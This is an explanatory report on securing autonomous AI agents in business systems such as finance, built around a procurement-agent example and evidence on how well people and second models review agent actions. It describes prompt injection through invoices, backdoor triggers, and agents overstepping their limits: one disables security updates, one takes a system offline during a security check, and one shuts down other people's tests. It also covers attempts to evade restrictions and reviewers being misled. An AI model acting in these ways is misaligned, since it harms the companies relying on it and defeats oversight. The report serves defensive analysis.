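# Security of AI agents on core business systems, and why the trustworthiness of the model matters more as they become autonomous

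## What are these agents, and what does it mean to trust a model?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as write text. The model alone, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. Once a company adds tools that send email and update supplier records, some of that text becomes commands that other software carries out. Companies are now connecting agents to their core business systems, the software they cannot run without: finance, customer records, email, production databases, and identity management, which controls who can log in to everything else.

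People who work on the security of these agents disagree about what to focus on. Some focus on the model's trustworthiness, roughly how far a company can rely on it to do the job it was given and nothing else. Others think no model should be relied on that much, and focus on safeguards, meaning any check outside the model that limits, screens or reverses what an agent does. The disagreement grows as companies give agents more autonomy, which is how much an agent does before a person reviews or approves its work.

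### From a goal to a changed record

In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. In one of its scenarios, which is the running example from here on, an organisation deploys an agent to handle procurement approvals and supplier correspondence by itself, and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and the contract archive.

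Suppose a supplier emails this agent an invoice for $18,400. The run goes roughly like this:

1. The goal. Someone at the company has written standing instructions, say "pay valid invoices on time", and set a trigger, which is a condition that starts the agent. Here the trigger is new mail in the invoices inbox.
2. The material. Software around the model collects the email, the attached invoice, the contract and any notes saved from earlier runs, and hands all of it to the model as text, together with the instructions.
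3. The choice. The model works through that text and produces a next action. First it might look up the agreed price, then approve the payment.
4. The tool call. The action takes the form of a short structured command that names a tool and fills in its blanks: approve payment, this invoice, this amount, this bank account.
5. The credential. An ordinary program sends the command to the finance system along with a secret key or token that identifies the agent. The finance system checks whether that identity may approve payments. It does not check why the model produced the command.
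6. The change in the record. The finance system marks the invoice as approved, queues the transfer and logs the agent's identity beside it.

The result then goes back to the model as more text, and the cycle repeats until the job is finished. Some agents also start sub-agents to do parts of the job.

*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the same process into five stages: initialisation, input, inference, decision and execution. OpenClaw is an agent framework that people direct through messaging apps. During initialisation, before any invoice arrives, the agent loads its instructions, security settings and plugins. A bad plugin loaded at this stage can affect every later run.

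Most of the security literature focuses on a weakness in step 2, where the company's instructions and the stranger's invoice both reach the model as text. *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of the field by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), calls the resulting failure "instruction boundary collapse", in which the model treats content it should only process as an instruction. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a form, and the agent obeys them as if its user had given them. A line of tiny print on the invoice could be enough, if it said that the supplier had changed banks and gave a new account for payment. Outsiders have manipulated real agents with tricks not much more sophisticated than that.

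### The confused deputy and least privilege

In the Five Eyes scenario, the organisation gives the procurement agent wide access to reduce friction and reviews its permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that was considered low-risk, and uses carefully worded requests to make the agent modify contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs show a trusted identity doing its usual kind of work.

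Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program with wide permissions that someone tricks into using them for a person who lacks them. The attacker had no right to approve a payment, but the agent did, and it failed to recognize on whose behalf it was acting. Prompt injection is one way to confuse a deputy, but a polite request from the wrong person can also do it. In a second scenario in the guidance, which involves no break-in, an agent that installs software patches has write access across the file system. A malicious insider from outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both.

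The standard answer is least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. The rule is easy to break. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the examples of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Under least privilege, the procurement agent might be allowed to read contracts but not edit them, use a single mailbox, and make payments only up to a set limit, and it might have its permissions checked again at every request. The agencies recommend much more than this, and go as far as limiting agents to low-risk tasks.

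The rule can only go so far in this case, though, because approving payments is the task. If the company removes that permission, it is paying for an agent that only reads invoices. As long as the agent has it, some amount of money depends on what the model does with the text it reads. Both sides of the disagreement have to address that remaining risk.

### How an agent differs from ordinary software and from an employee

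Accounts departments automated invoice approval long before language models. A conventional program follows a rule that a programmer wrote, such as approving an invoice if the order number, supplier and amount match, and holding it otherwise. The same invoice gets the same result every time, and an auditor can read the rule. Text typed into the comments field doesn't affect the decision. Earlier software agents worked in a similar way, and Xu and colleagues describe them as dependent on predefined rules and limited in their ability to adapt.

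Companies want language models for their flexibility: a model can process an invoice that arrives as a crooked phone photo in Portuguese. But nobody wrote down the rule the model follows, so testers can't read it to check it. They can try thousands of invoices and still know little about how the model will handle one they didn't think of.

An accounts clerk can cope with the crooked photo too, though clerks also fall for fake invoices. But a clerk who finds a request odd can ask a colleague, and one who colludes with a fraudster can lose the job and perhaps go to prison. Clerks also process a limited number of invoices in a day, which gives colleagues some time to notice a pattern. An agent has no job to lose, and it works through the queue about as fast as the finance system responds. Sign-off limits, split duties and annual audits were developed for human clerks, and the Five Eyes agencies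 warn that controls designed for people "do not always translate effectively to autonomous AI agents".

A clerk's password belongs to one person, but companies sometimes share one key among several agents or leave a key unchanged. The guidance lists both practices among the reasons attackers can steal keys and act under an agent's name.

### How many companies use them

Official statistics cover AI in general fairly well but include little on agents. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in September 2023. Only 18% used language models, the technology agents depend on, and the ONS does not list agents among the types of AI it counts. In Germany, 37% of firms with at least ten staff used AI in 2026, up from 26% the year before, according to *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen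 nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a release from Destatis, the federal statistics office. In the United States, where the survey includes the smallest employers, the share stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Surveys of executives give far higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms were actively using AI. The ONS attributes much of the gap to the wording of the question. Executives tend to say yes when asked whether their firm uses AI anywhere, while questions about use by workers or in specific business functions produce lower figures. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), the Census Bureau changed its survey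 question in November 2025 from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, so American figures from before and after that date aren't directly comparable.

The best official figure on business use of AI agents dates from February to May 2025, when a telephone survey for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology found that 7% of businesses using AI had adopted agentic AI (DSIT, *AI Adoption Research*, 2026). The survey excluded firms with fewer than five employees. Only 16% of businesses used AI at the time, so about 1% used agents. A second wave of 3,503 interviews followed in early 2026, and the government published the results in October as the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham,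 2026) reports that overall AI use had doubled to 32%. The share using agents has probably risen too.

Canada's figure looks higher, but it includes website chatbots that answer questions about opening hours and can't change any records. In Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 28.2% of businesses using AI reported using "virtual agents or chat bots", which works out at about 5% of all businesses.

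Large companies are well ahead of these averages. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents in one or more functions, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations barely changed. These percentages warrant some caution because McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI and did not use a national statistics office's sample. The gap between large and small firms is more credible because official surveys find the same pattern for AI in general.

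The procurement agent is probably not typical yet. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a special supplement to the Census survey. About 117,000 American businesses answered it, around one in ten of those asked. Firms that used AI most often applied it to sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Sourcing, which includes procurement, was among the functions least likely to use any AI. Two thirds of the firms using AI did so only to help with tasks that people still do. None of these figures shows how many agents can write to a finance system, which a security team would most want to know.

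### Levels of autonomy

Companies can give the same agent very different amounts of freedom. At the lowest level, the procurement agent only makes suggestions. It reads the invoice and drafts a recommendation, then a clerk opens the finance system and approves the payment by hand. At the next level, the agent prepares the payment in full and waits for a person to approve or reject it. At the highest level, it acts alone, and people learn what it did only if they read the log.

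Real deployments mix levels of autonomy. A company might let an agent pay anything under $500 alone, require it to ask a manager about larger sums, and allow it only to suggest changes to contracts. It therefore makes more sense to ask how autonomous an agent is for a given action than overall.

In the 2025 wave of the UK survey, 84% of businesses using AI told DSIT that people gave at least some input or checking to what their AI produced, and 2% said there was none. However, 85% of those businesses were using AI for language and text generation, and a draft letter is much easier to check than several hundred payments.

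### Four parts of trustworthiness

"Can we trust the model?" combines several questions. A model can be excellent in one respect and poor in another, and the remedies differ, so it helps to split trustworthiness into four parts.

| Part | What the company relies on | How the procurement agent could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The model does the task correctly | It pays one invoice twice because the supplier sent it in two formats |
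| Resistance to manipulation | The model ignores instructions from people with no right to give them | It sends a payment to a new bank account because a line in the invoice said so |
| Alignment with the user's aims | The model stays within what its user wants | Told to clear the backlog, it approves disputed invoices to make the queue shorter |
| Freedom from tampering | Nobody has planted hidden behaviour in the model | It approves any invoice containing a certain phrase, because someone trained it to before the company installed it |

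Two of these failures are called misalignment and backdoors. A model is misaligned when it pursues something its developer or user does not want, without an attacker prompting it. In an example from the Five Eyes guidance, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require reboots. A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as the phrase in the last row.

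The split fits reasonably well with how Xu and colleagues sort threats by origin. "Endogenous" threats come from flaws in the agent itself, such as poor reasoning and misaligned values. "Exogenous" threats come from outside adversaries, through attacks such as prompt injection and backdoors. A third group arises when agents interact with tools, people and one another. Much of this third group lies outside the model, in the design of the system around it.

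The distinction between competence and alignment is the hardest to maintain. Deng and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that was asked for a basic security check and then changed firewall settings and restarted services until the system was unreachable. Nobody attacked it, and each step looked defensible by itself. The agent may have misunderstood the request, or it may have understood and gone beyond what the user wanted. The logs and the outage would look much the same either way. The Five Eyes agencies understandably put misread instructions and unwanted goals under one heading. The difference still matters to a buyer, because better skills and clearer instructions should help with misread instructions, but there is less reason to expect them to fix unwanted goals.

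Studies also differ in which parts of an agent they assume are sound. Deng and colleagues assume the model's own files are sound and leave tampering with them out of scope, which is normal for a study of attacks through web pages and plugins. Some AI safety researchers use "trusted model" more narrowly, to mean a model they judge too weak to be dangerous. Such a model can still make mistakes, such as paying the same invoice twice.

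## Why would the model matter more when people step back?

When a clerk approves every payment by hand, a bad recommendation from the procurement agent wastes a few minutes of the clerk's time. When the agent pays without asking, the same mistake costs the company money. Hence the claim that companies need more trustworthy models as people step back. In steps, the argument goes:

1. Every model produces some harmful actions.
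2. People who review an agent's work stop some of those actions before they do damage.
3. As a company gives an agent more autonomy, the agent takes more actions and people review a smaller share of them.
4. So more harmful actions reach the company's records, unless something else stops them.
5. The company's losses therefore depend more heavily on how often the model produces a harmful action, which is to say on its trustworthiness.

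Hardly anyone disputes step 1. Michael von Gablenz of the reinsurer Munich Re, quoted in Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*, says even the best model will always have some chance of making mistakes. On step 3, Kalinich (2025), of the insurance broker Aon, told the US Senate that agents were already carrying out financial transactions with minimal human oversight. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) adds that people become less able in practice to monitor and correct agents as the agents gain skills and tools.

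*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes most of this argument. It holds that risk grows with the control a user gives up, and that autonomy amplifies flaws already in the underlying model because one error feeds the next. But it recommends limiting autonomy rather than improving the model. It says developers should keep some human control and never build the most autonomous kind of agent, which writes and runs its own code without set limits. The procurement agent would sit one level below that on the paper's scale.

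Anthropic, which develops Claude, applies similar reasoning to its own models. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) starts from the premise that a model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and succeeds, and assesses the two separately. The company would consider serious harm very unlikely from models that could not reliably do complex technical tasks and that worked only with heavy human review of the results. It is more concerned about models that routinely do major technical work with very little oversight. The assessment leaves out honest mistakes, which a procurement department would want to include.

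### The procurement agent's losses as a formula

Anthropic's two questions become a rough estimate of cost once the number of actions and the size of the losses come in:

expected loss = N × p × (1 − d) × L

N is the number of actions the agent takes in a month, and p is the chance that each one is harmful. A check stops a harmful action with probability d, so the action gets through with probability 1 − d. L is the average loss from a harmful action that gets through.

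These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the procurement agent takes 10,000 actions a month, and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Clerks catch nine out of ten harmful actions, and each one they miss costs $50,000. On average, the agent takes one harmful action a month, which has a one-in-ten chance of getting through, so the expected loss is $5,000 a month.

Now suppose the company drops the review. The agent no longer has to wait for clerks, so it takes on ten times the work. It takes ten harmful actions a month, nobody stops them, and the expected loss rises to $500,000. To get back to $5,000 by improving the model alone, the company would need a model that goes wrong once in 1,000,000 actions, a hundred times less often than the current one.

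The savings from a better model grow by the same factor. Halving p saves the company $2,500 a month with review and $250,000 a month without it.

Dropping the review might still save money. The expected loss per action rises from 50 cents to $5, but a clerk who spends ten minutes on each payment may well cost more than the $4.50 difference. Whether the company should drop the review depends largely on factors that the expected loss, as an average, doesn't capture.

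The closest published version of the formula is in Nagaraj and Lee's *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). Both work for the Federal Reserve but write in their own names. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance of default, the share they would lose and the amount at stake. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this to agents by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius", meaning how far the harm spreads. Their numbers are also illustrative, and they describe fitting the formula to data from real deployments as the central open problem.

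### What the average leaves out

Some of an agent's actions can't be undone. A bank may be able to return a transfer if the company reports it within hours, but nobody can take back a confidential contract that the agent has emailed to a competitor. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that buy and pay, argues that research on language model security often neglects irreversibility in finance, and that agents bring new kinds of risk once people review them only periodically or not at all. Much of the survey covers blockchain payments, which are especially hard to reverse.

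If an action is irreversible, only a check made beforehand can count towards d. Nagaraj and Lee state this as a theorem that detection and reversal can't work against irreversible harm, however much is spent on them, which leaves only prevention. However, the theorem assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. This is reasonable for an agent that pays within seconds while a monitor reads its log, but it doesn't fit a company that holds every payment to a new bank account until a clerk approves it. Nagaraj and Lee would probably count such a hold as prevention. The theorem is a good reason to place checks before the action, but it doesn't show that human review is useless.

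An agent that works faster can also make more errors before anyone notices. At 100,000 actions a month, the agent takes about 3,300 a day. If a supplier changes its invoice layout and the agent starts to misread one invoice in fifty, it could make around 67 bad payments before anyone looks at the next morning's report, compared with about seven at the old volume. The insurer Chubb notes in a guide for risk managers that AI incidents unfold faster than companies respond and that errors repeat across transactions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise warn that agents can outpace human monitoring.

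A day may be an optimistic estimate of how long a fault goes unnoticed. In 2026, several of Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The earliest incident went undetected for about three months, according to the company's own account, cited in a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. If a company that specialises in AI can miss an intrusion for months, an accounts department should be careful about assuming that d is 0.9.

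Rare, very large losses can also make the average misleading. An average of $50,000 could mean that every harmful action costs about $50,000, or that 999 out of 1,000 cost $10,000 and the last one costs $40 million, perhaps because the agent redirected a year of payments meant for a major supplier. At ten harmful actions a month, the company would wait more than eight years on average for the $40 million loss. Until then, it would record losses of about $100,000 a month, a fifth of the true expected figure, and the decision to drop the review would look better every year.

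The worst cases may be getting worse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the invented refund policies of 2022 with the wrongful death lawsuits of 2025, and argues that models are gaining capability faster than reliability. A few notorious cases are weak evidence of a trend, and these came from what AI systems told people rather than from agents changing company records. Trout's employer also sells AI insurance. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Insurance Business) reports that some people in the industry have raised that conflict of interest and questioned whether the warnings are overstated.

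### When many agents share one model

Insurers worry most about simultaneous losses. Kalinich has said the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's agent, but not a supplier failure that causes a thousand losses at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*.

A made-up example shows why the average can't capture this. Suppose 1,000 companies each run an agent with a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a $500 million loss. Their combined losses average $500 million a year whether the agents fail independently or all together. If the failures are independent, about one company a year has such a loss, and five or more should have one in the same year only about once in 270 years. If all the agents run on one model and fail for the same reason, there are no losses in 999 years out of 1,000,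 and in the remaining year the companies lose $500 billion.

The real market falls between these extremes but is fairly concentrated. Trout and colleagues report that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers.

Buying from different providers helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined whether models give the same wrong answers. On one set of questions, a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong about 22% of the time, and in 99.87% of those cases they gave the same answer, though the two have no publicly stated connection. That pair was an extreme case, and both models are now old. More worryingly, accurate models tended to agree more in their errors than inaccurate ones. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that different models often share training data,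 design and training methods, which is a likely cause.

People also make the same mistakes as each other. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers worked separately from the same specification, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in which coding agents running on 23 models wrote 48 programs to the original specification. Many of those programs also failed on the same inputs.

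Shared failures also matter inside a single company, especially if it replaces the reviewing clerk with a second agent. Suppose the second agent caught 90% of mistakes in testing. With ten harmful actions a month, one should get through, at a cost of $50,000. But if five of the ten come from a blind spot both agents share, the second agent misses all five and catches 4.5 of the rest. Then 5.5 get through, and the expected loss is $275,000. The formula still works only if d is the chance of catching the mistakes this particular agent makes.

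*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) raises this concern about its own design for managing investments, in which 21 agents each propose a portfolio and another agent oversees them. If they all share a model, the apparent diversification could be "a single hidden bet". The paper suggests mixing models from several providers and including conventional programs that don't use a language model.

This complicates the argument that companies should look for the most trustworthy model. If they all choose the same one, each has a lower probability of failure, p, but they are more likely to fail on the same day. Nagaraj and Lee calculate that when a group of agents shares a model, part of the risk remains however large the group grows. They want limits on shared dependence before anything goes wrong. An advantage of sharing a model is that one repair by the provider fixes every agent, but the repair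 doesn't recover money already transferred.

### Other ways to get the same result

Because the formula is a product, a hundredfold cut in any factor has the same effect on the expected loss. These are some of the ways to bring the unreviewed agent's $500,000 back down to $5,000, still at 100,000 actions a month:

| Approach | p | d | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | $50,000 |
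| A much better model | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | $50,000 |
| A strong automatic check | 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 | $50,000 |
| A tight limit on losses | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | $500 |
| Some of each | 1 in 50,000 | 0.8 | $12,500 |

When people stop reviewing, the model matters more, but so does every other remaining safeguard. Halving L would also save $250,000 a month. The argument therefore doesn't show that companies should put their effort into the model. That would require evidence that reducing p is easier than raising d or cutting L.

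Most of those who reject the conclusion do so at this point. The Five Eyes agencies agree that autonomy amplifies the impact of flaws, but advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. Nagaraj and Lee argue that removing a dangerous ability from an agent protects against attackers of any skill, while detection has to keep improving as attackers do. Renee Davis's guest column for SiliconANGLE, *Agents expose the limitations of trust* (2026), argues that which platform to trust is increasingly the wrong question, and that companies should ask for records of an agent's actions that outsiders can verify.

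The alternatives also have drawbacks. A $500 limit would stop the agent from paying the $18,400 invoice, which is the job the company bought it for. Limits and checks cover only the kinds of harm somebody anticipated, whereas a model that goes wrong less often also helps with unforeseen ones. Insurers seem inclined to consider both the model and its safeguards, and Trout and colleagues recommend that they base prices on the safeguards as well as the agent's scores in performance tests.

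### Better models get harder jobs

The best-documented case suggests that it is hard to count on models improving fast enough to keep losses from rising as companies loosen their supervision. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a developer's report on the testing of a new model, for Claude Mythos Preview. The company judged it the best-aligned model it had released, but thought it probably also carried the greatest alignment-related risk.

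Anthropic explains this with an analogy to mountain guides. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice but gets hired for more dangerous climbs, so the clients can end up at greater risk. Similarly, a more capable model can do more damage when it acts on a bad intention or a misunderstanding, and ordinary users often find its work hard to follow. Because it is usually reliable, people also give it more freedom and watch it less. In the formula, p went down, but N and L probably went up, and d may have fallen.

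The system card reports that, in Anthropic's internal use, automated monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's outputs, and many of the attempts failed. The invented p in the worked example is therefore not absurd, although an output is not the same as a payment and most of these attempts did no harm. The exceptions could be serious. When a researcher asked an earlier version of the model to stop one test, it shut down all the similar tests other people were running, despite warnings to be careful.

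Anthropic considered the model its best aligned, but still urged outside users not to deploy it where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. In effect, it told them to limit L. A company has little commercial reason to exaggerate such a warning about its own product.

Newer models aren't necessarily better on every measure, either. Mythos 5 came out after Mythos Preview and got the best result yet on an outside test of prompt injection, but Anthropic found it slightly less aligned. Anthropic had rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August it had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", according to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

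### An attacker chooses the inputs

So far p has been a fixed rate. That is reasonable for honest invoices, since next month's will look much like this month's. But a fraudster can keep changing the wording of an invoice until one version gets the agent to pay into a new account. For that wording, p may be close to 1, and the fraudster can send it to every other company whose agent runs on the same model.

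An attacker can defeat a model that looks reliable just by trying many times. Suppose the procurement agent resists 99 out of 100 attempts and each attempt is independent. An attacker who sends 300 emails then has about a 95% chance that at least one works, and the emails cost almost nothing.

The attacker can also choose an invoice large enough to be worth stealing and send it when few people are watching, which changes both L and d. Nagaraj and Lee write that a deliberate attack "turns every parameter of nature into an attacker's choice". In their model, an attacker with limited effort shifts towards irreversible actions when detection improves. A widely shared model is also a more attractive target, because the attacker has to find a weakness only once and could gain more from it when more agents share it.

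A buyer therefore needs to know p both on ordinary invoices, where it is a fair measure of competence, and against an attacker who keeps trying, where it measures resistance to manipulation. A model could improve tenfold on the first measure while hardly improving on the second. A payment limit enforced by the finance system applies however clever the email is, but an attacker who learns the limit can send more invoices, each just below it.

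## How closely are agents supervised, by people or by other agents?

The worked example assumed that clerks catch nine out of ten harmful actions. The reviewers researchers have measured do much worse. Most of the measurements come from coding agents, which write and run software for a developer, because programmers adopted agents first and the companies that sell coding agents can see how people use them.

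### How long agents run alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with products that other companies have built on its models. The median Claude Code turn, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, lasted about 45 seconds. The threshold for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so it was probably due partly to users becoming more willing to let the agent keep working.

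OpenAI estimated that by May 2026, 80.6% of sampled individual users of its coding agent, Codex, had made at least one request that would take a person over 30 minutes, and 25.6% had made one that would take over eight hours. According to Buteau, who summarised the study on a personal site, 28.6% of OpenAI's staff managed five or more agents at once during the study week, while about two thirds of outside users never ran two together. The Next Web points out that every number in the study comes from a company with a financial interest in the product. The same is true of Anthropic's numbers.

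There is less evidence about supervision outside coding. Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls from other companies' products and found that 73% seemed to have a person in the loop in some way, and that only 0.8% looked irreversible. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and finance made up a few percent at most. Claude classified each call separately, without access to any review that happened elsewhere. Being in the loop "in some way" may also involve much less than approving the action. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, which are also the hardest to check afterwards.

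### How often people say yes

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before most commands by default. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users' settings are better evidence, since a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. At some point, 62% of users had either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

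Supervision also varies with experience. In Anthropic's autonomy study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%, though part of the rise may reflect who stayed, since people who dislike the tool rarely reach 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible for code, where a developer can usually undo a bad edit, but interrupting the procurement agent after it has sent a transfer is too late to stop the transfer.

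Independent data show a similar pattern. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users both hear about more problems and approve more actions. The sample is not representative, and the researchers excluded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because respondents had finished implausibly fast.

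### Why approval weakens

The most obvious reason not to have a person approve each action is the number of requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a walled-off area where the agent may work freely. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user to ask for approval, often for something as routine as fetching a web page. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people keep clicking "approve" but stop paying attention to what they are approving.

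*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners described giving up on review because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. It warns that repeated approval may therefore reflect habit and a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A company that widens an agent's permissions because its staff always approve its actions could be mistaking their fatigue for evidence that the agent is reliable.

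Many requests are also hard to judge, even for an attentive user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. All 290 reports describe failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often a hasty approval does harm.

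A reviewer can check the logs for more detail, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that these can be enormous, repetitive and loosely structured. A clerk in a hurry will instead read a summary written by the agent under review. If the procurement agent has mistaken a delivery note for an invoice, its summary will probably report a valid invoice. The clerk would have to open the original document to find the mistake, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

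### What reviewers catch

In the largest experiment, which was Anthropic's, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing human approval with an automatic check. Clerks who handle their own employer's money should catch more than 13.6% of harmful actions, but they could still catch far fewer than the 90% assumed in the worked example. At 13.6%, the expected loss with review would be $43,200 a month instead of $5,000, and the company would depend on its model almost as heavily as one that had dropped the review.

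In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch, and the instructions had warned that those checks covered only the basics. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

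Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same is true in accounting, the best reviewer is someone who could have processed the invoice without the agent, and a company that replaces such people with agents will have fewer people who can review the agents' work well.

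The same experiment tested whether seeing the agent's code fail makes people more careful. Participants caught half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. Although eleven cases are too few for a reliable estimate, they give no reason to expect one bad incident to keep an accounts department alert for long.

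Supervision helps with some problems. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for instance with hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the tricks when supervising an agent. They also focused on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page.

### The case for asking less often

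Human review is expensive. At ten minutes per payment, checking 10,000 payments a month takes about 1,670 hours, or the work of roughly ten full-time clerks. If tired reviewers catch only one dangerous command in twenty, the company is paying for review that gives it little protection. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted its automatic check finished about 25% more code changes, though keen teams may have adopted it first, which could explain some of the difference.

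People may judge better when they see fewer but weightier requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent put to them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. *SWE-chat* (2026), an academic collection of real coding sessions with nearly two million tool calls, found a similar pattern. The command that ends the planning stage made up 0.1% of all calls but 14.7% of the last calls in a turn, which *SWE-chat* interprets as a sign that users often step in just before the agent starts to carry out a plan. However, people reject plans for many reasons, including taste, so a high rejection rate doesn't show that they are catching dangers.

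*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. In its experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

- One group approved or denied every action, and blocked about 60% of the seven.
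- A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged, including all seven, and blocked about 54%.
- A third group wrote its own standing rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never"), saw about 11 requests each, and blocked about 40%. Most people chose "ask" for nearly everything and then said yes two thirds of the time when an unrequested action came up.

Fewer requests did not improve participants' judgement here. But fewer requests are supposed to help mainly by reducing fatigue, and eighteen decisions in about eleven minutes would hardly tire anyone. Some of the unrequested actions were also fairly welcome. For example, 88% of the first group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The idea still needs to be tested on people who have been approving invoices for hours.

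### A second model as the reviewer

OpenAI and Anthropic both use a second model to review risky actions before they run, so that people see only the important requests. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewing model approved 713 of 720 requests and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the denied requests, which left three for a person to handle.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that the reviewer should be separate from the working agent because training pushes the working agent to finish its task, so it tends to treat an approval step as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should go ahead. In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of the actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

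In the 1,053-tester experiment, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 (89%) of the same dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. The testers blocked only six that the check let through, so using both would have stopped 943. In a separate trial, the check missed 7% of attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research, even after Anthropic had strengthened it. OpenAI's testers also misled its reviewer, and the company says the reviewer does not guarantee security. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

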